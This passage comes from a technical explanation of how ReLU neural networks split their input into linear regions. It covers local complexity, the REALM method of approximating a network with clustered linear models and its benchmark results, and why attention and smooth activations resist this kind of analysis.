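The number of regions that contain data depends on the number of examples and does not show how close each example is to a border. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) instead measure how densely creases are packed around the data, a quantity they call local complexity. They add small random noise to each unit's constant, calculate the average amount of crease per unit of volume near an input, and average the result over the data.

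Estimating it does not require a list of regions. Each unit that can affect the output contributes the steepness of its sum at the input, multiplied by the probability density of the noise value that would make the unit switch exactly there.

For example, suppose a unit with one input computes the sum x − 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to it. The crease density is about 4 per unit of length at x = 0.5 and about 0.5 at x = 0.3. If the unit instead computes 2x − 1 with the same noise, and its outgoing weight is halved, the network's function stays the same, but the density doubles at 0.5 and falls almost to zero at 0.3. Local complexity therefore depends on the weights as well as the function they compute.

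Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, the local complexity dropped, the output became flatter around the data, and the network became more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause a mistake. Humayun and colleagues had earlier found a similar late drop in the number of regions near the data, with the remaining creases concentrated around the boundary between classes.

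The theory partly explains these results. Patel and Montúfar prove that small weights limit local complexity, which fits their finding that it is typically lower with stronger weight decay. They also prove that low local complexity limits how steep the output can be on average, but this limit depends on the steepness of the network's later layers, which also changes during training. They note that the relationship can be more complicated in practice and leave a full analysis of the training dynamics as an open problem.

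Longer training may make exact formulas valid over larger areas. But if the output is almost flat around an example, the formula's slopes are all close to zero. The formula then shows that small changes to the input hardly affect the output, but it explains little about why the network assigned the example to one class rather than another.

### REALM: one linear model per cluster of patterns

REALM (September 2026) uses the network's activation patterns to build a smaller, approximate set of linear models. It first trains a deep teacher network, then trains a student with a single wide hidden layer (256 units for tabular data, 512 for images) to imitate it. Using a single hidden layer avoids the bent borders between linear regions that deep networks produce.

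Next, REALM divides the student's activation patterns into a chosen number of clusters and fits one linear model for each. The prediction is an average of these models' outputs, weighted by how well the input's pattern matches each cluster. One weight is usually close to 1, so a single linear model determines most of the prediction. For tabular data, if a cluster has too few real examples, REALM adds artificial ones labelled by the teacher.

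A separate logistic regression, with one set of slopes per cluster, learns to classify examples into the clusters from their inputs. It explains why an example belongs to its cluster, and the cluster's linear model explains the prediction.

The tests covered three tabular data sets and three image data sets. The tabular tasks were to predict hourly bicycle rentals, house values in California and the type of forest on a patch of land. The table gives the root mean squared error for bicycles and houses, where lower is better, and the AUC for forests, where higher is better.

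| Data | Clusters | Linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Houses | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.461 |
| Forests | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.986 |

REALM was clearly better than a single linear model and also beat two earlier methods that derive mixtures of linear models from neural networks. The student was almost as accurate as the teacher, so most of the loss in accuracy came from replacing the student with a few linear models, which raised the error by 57% on the bicycle data.

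REALM also beat generalized additive models on all three data sets, but this comparison is weak. The additive models had larger errors than the linear model for bicycles (241.1) and houses (1.050), even though an additive model can represent any linear one, so they were probably poorly fitted. The tests also did not include explainable boosting machines.

The separate classifier identified the clusters almost perfectly for bicycles and forests, with AUCs of 0.988 and 1.000. For houses, its AUC was only 0.738, so its explanation of the 150 clusters is much less reliable. The linear models also used nearly all the inputs. A reader of the house model would have to interpret 150 formulas with eight slopes each. The slope for a house's age, for instance, is positive in some clusters and negative in others.

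The image data were handwritten digits (MNIST), five kinds of flower, and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). REALM nearly matched the teacher on digits, and it was more accurate on all three data sets than the earlier method that could handle images. Many clusters looked meaningful. REALM grouped digits by writing style, separating slanted digits from upright ones, and grouped dogs partly by pose.

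For images, however, the linear models act on learned features instead of pixels. The student's convolutional filters turn each digit into 2,304 numbers and each flower or CIFAR-10 photograph into 384. A slope shows how much one of these features matters, but understanding the feature requires further analysis, such as maps of where it is active in the image.

### Finer clusters and stable assignment

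More clusters can follow a curved function more closely, but they leave less data for each linear model and make it easier for noise to move an input into another cluster. REALM's theoretical analysis gives an upper bound on the probability of such a move. It assumes that each of K clusters has a linear score and that the highest score wins. The bound is

exp(−½(r − √(2 ln(K − 1)))²),

where r measures the gap between the two highest scores relative to the noise. The bound is useful only if r is larger than the square root. With r = 5, it is about 1.5% for 10 clusters and 18% for 150. The calculation holds r fixed, although adding clusters would often reduce the gap as well.

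In experiments with 5 to 200 clusters, the best number depended on the data. The error for bicycles was lowest with 10 clusters, at 134.7, and then rose. For houses and forests, accuracy improved up to 200 clusters, but the main tests used fewer, trading some accuracy for readability. On CIFAR-10, performance fell steadily as clusters were added. These experiments measured accuracy but not how often inputs changed cluster, so they support only part of the theory.

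The variant of REALM that comes closest to an explicit partition uses the separate classifier, instead of the student, to assign inputs to clusters. For tabular data, the region where one cluster has the highest score is then a convex polyhedron with at most K − 1 borders, or 29 for the forest data. In the tests, this variant was slightly better than the standard version on the bicycle and house data, and its worst result relative to that version was on the flower data, where it was 1.6% worse. It still averages the linear models near the borders, so the function is exactly piecewise linear only if a modeller makes it use the highest-scoring cluster alone.

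### Large networks, attention and smooth activations

Computing the formula for one input remains feasible in much larger ReLU networks. Convolutions are weighted sums, and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, is also piecewise linear. But for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the exact formula has 150,528 slopes per class, one for each input value. Barua and colleagues consider it impractical to extract every region except in very small networks. Listing only the regions that contain data would probably not simplify a network with millions of units either, since a network with 160 hidden units already had almost one region per credit application.

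Many current models, including most large language models, are not piecewise linear. Their hidden units often use smooth activations such as GELU, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The slope of a smooth activation changes continuously, so a list of on/off states does not determine a linear formula. The slopes of the output at any input still give a linear formula, but that formula is only approximate for nearby inputs.

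Attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words, is another obstacle. It computes a score for each word, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of numbers derived from the words. The inputs thus affect both the weights and the numbers being averaged. In a simple case with two words represented by the numbers 1 and x, which are also their scores, the output is

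(e + x·eˣ)/(e + eˣ).

When x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0.73, 1, 1.73 and 2.76, and its slope changes throughout. Choosing only the word with the highest score would not restore flat borders, because real attention scores are products of numbers from two words, so the surface where two scores are equal is usually curved. Holding the attention weights fixed at their values for a particular text makes the attention step linear, but the formula then leaves out how changing the text would change the weights.

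A sparse mixture of linear maps could replace part of a trained ReLU network with something closer to an explicit partition. For each input, a router selects a few maps from a large set and adds their outputs. If it selects the maps with the highest linear scores, each possible selection has a convex region and an exact formula. With 1,000 maps and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible selections, but a reader would not have to study each one separately because they all draw on the same 1,000 maps.

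A ReLU layer already has this form, since each active unit adds its own simple linear map to the output. A mixture is easier to understand only if fewer maps are active at once or if each map has a recognizable role. Its output can also jump when the selection of maps changes. Weighting the maps by smoothly varying router scores helps with training, but the function is then no longer linear within each region. A mixture that imitates an existing smooth layer only approximates it, and replacing that layer does not change the attention in the rest of the model.
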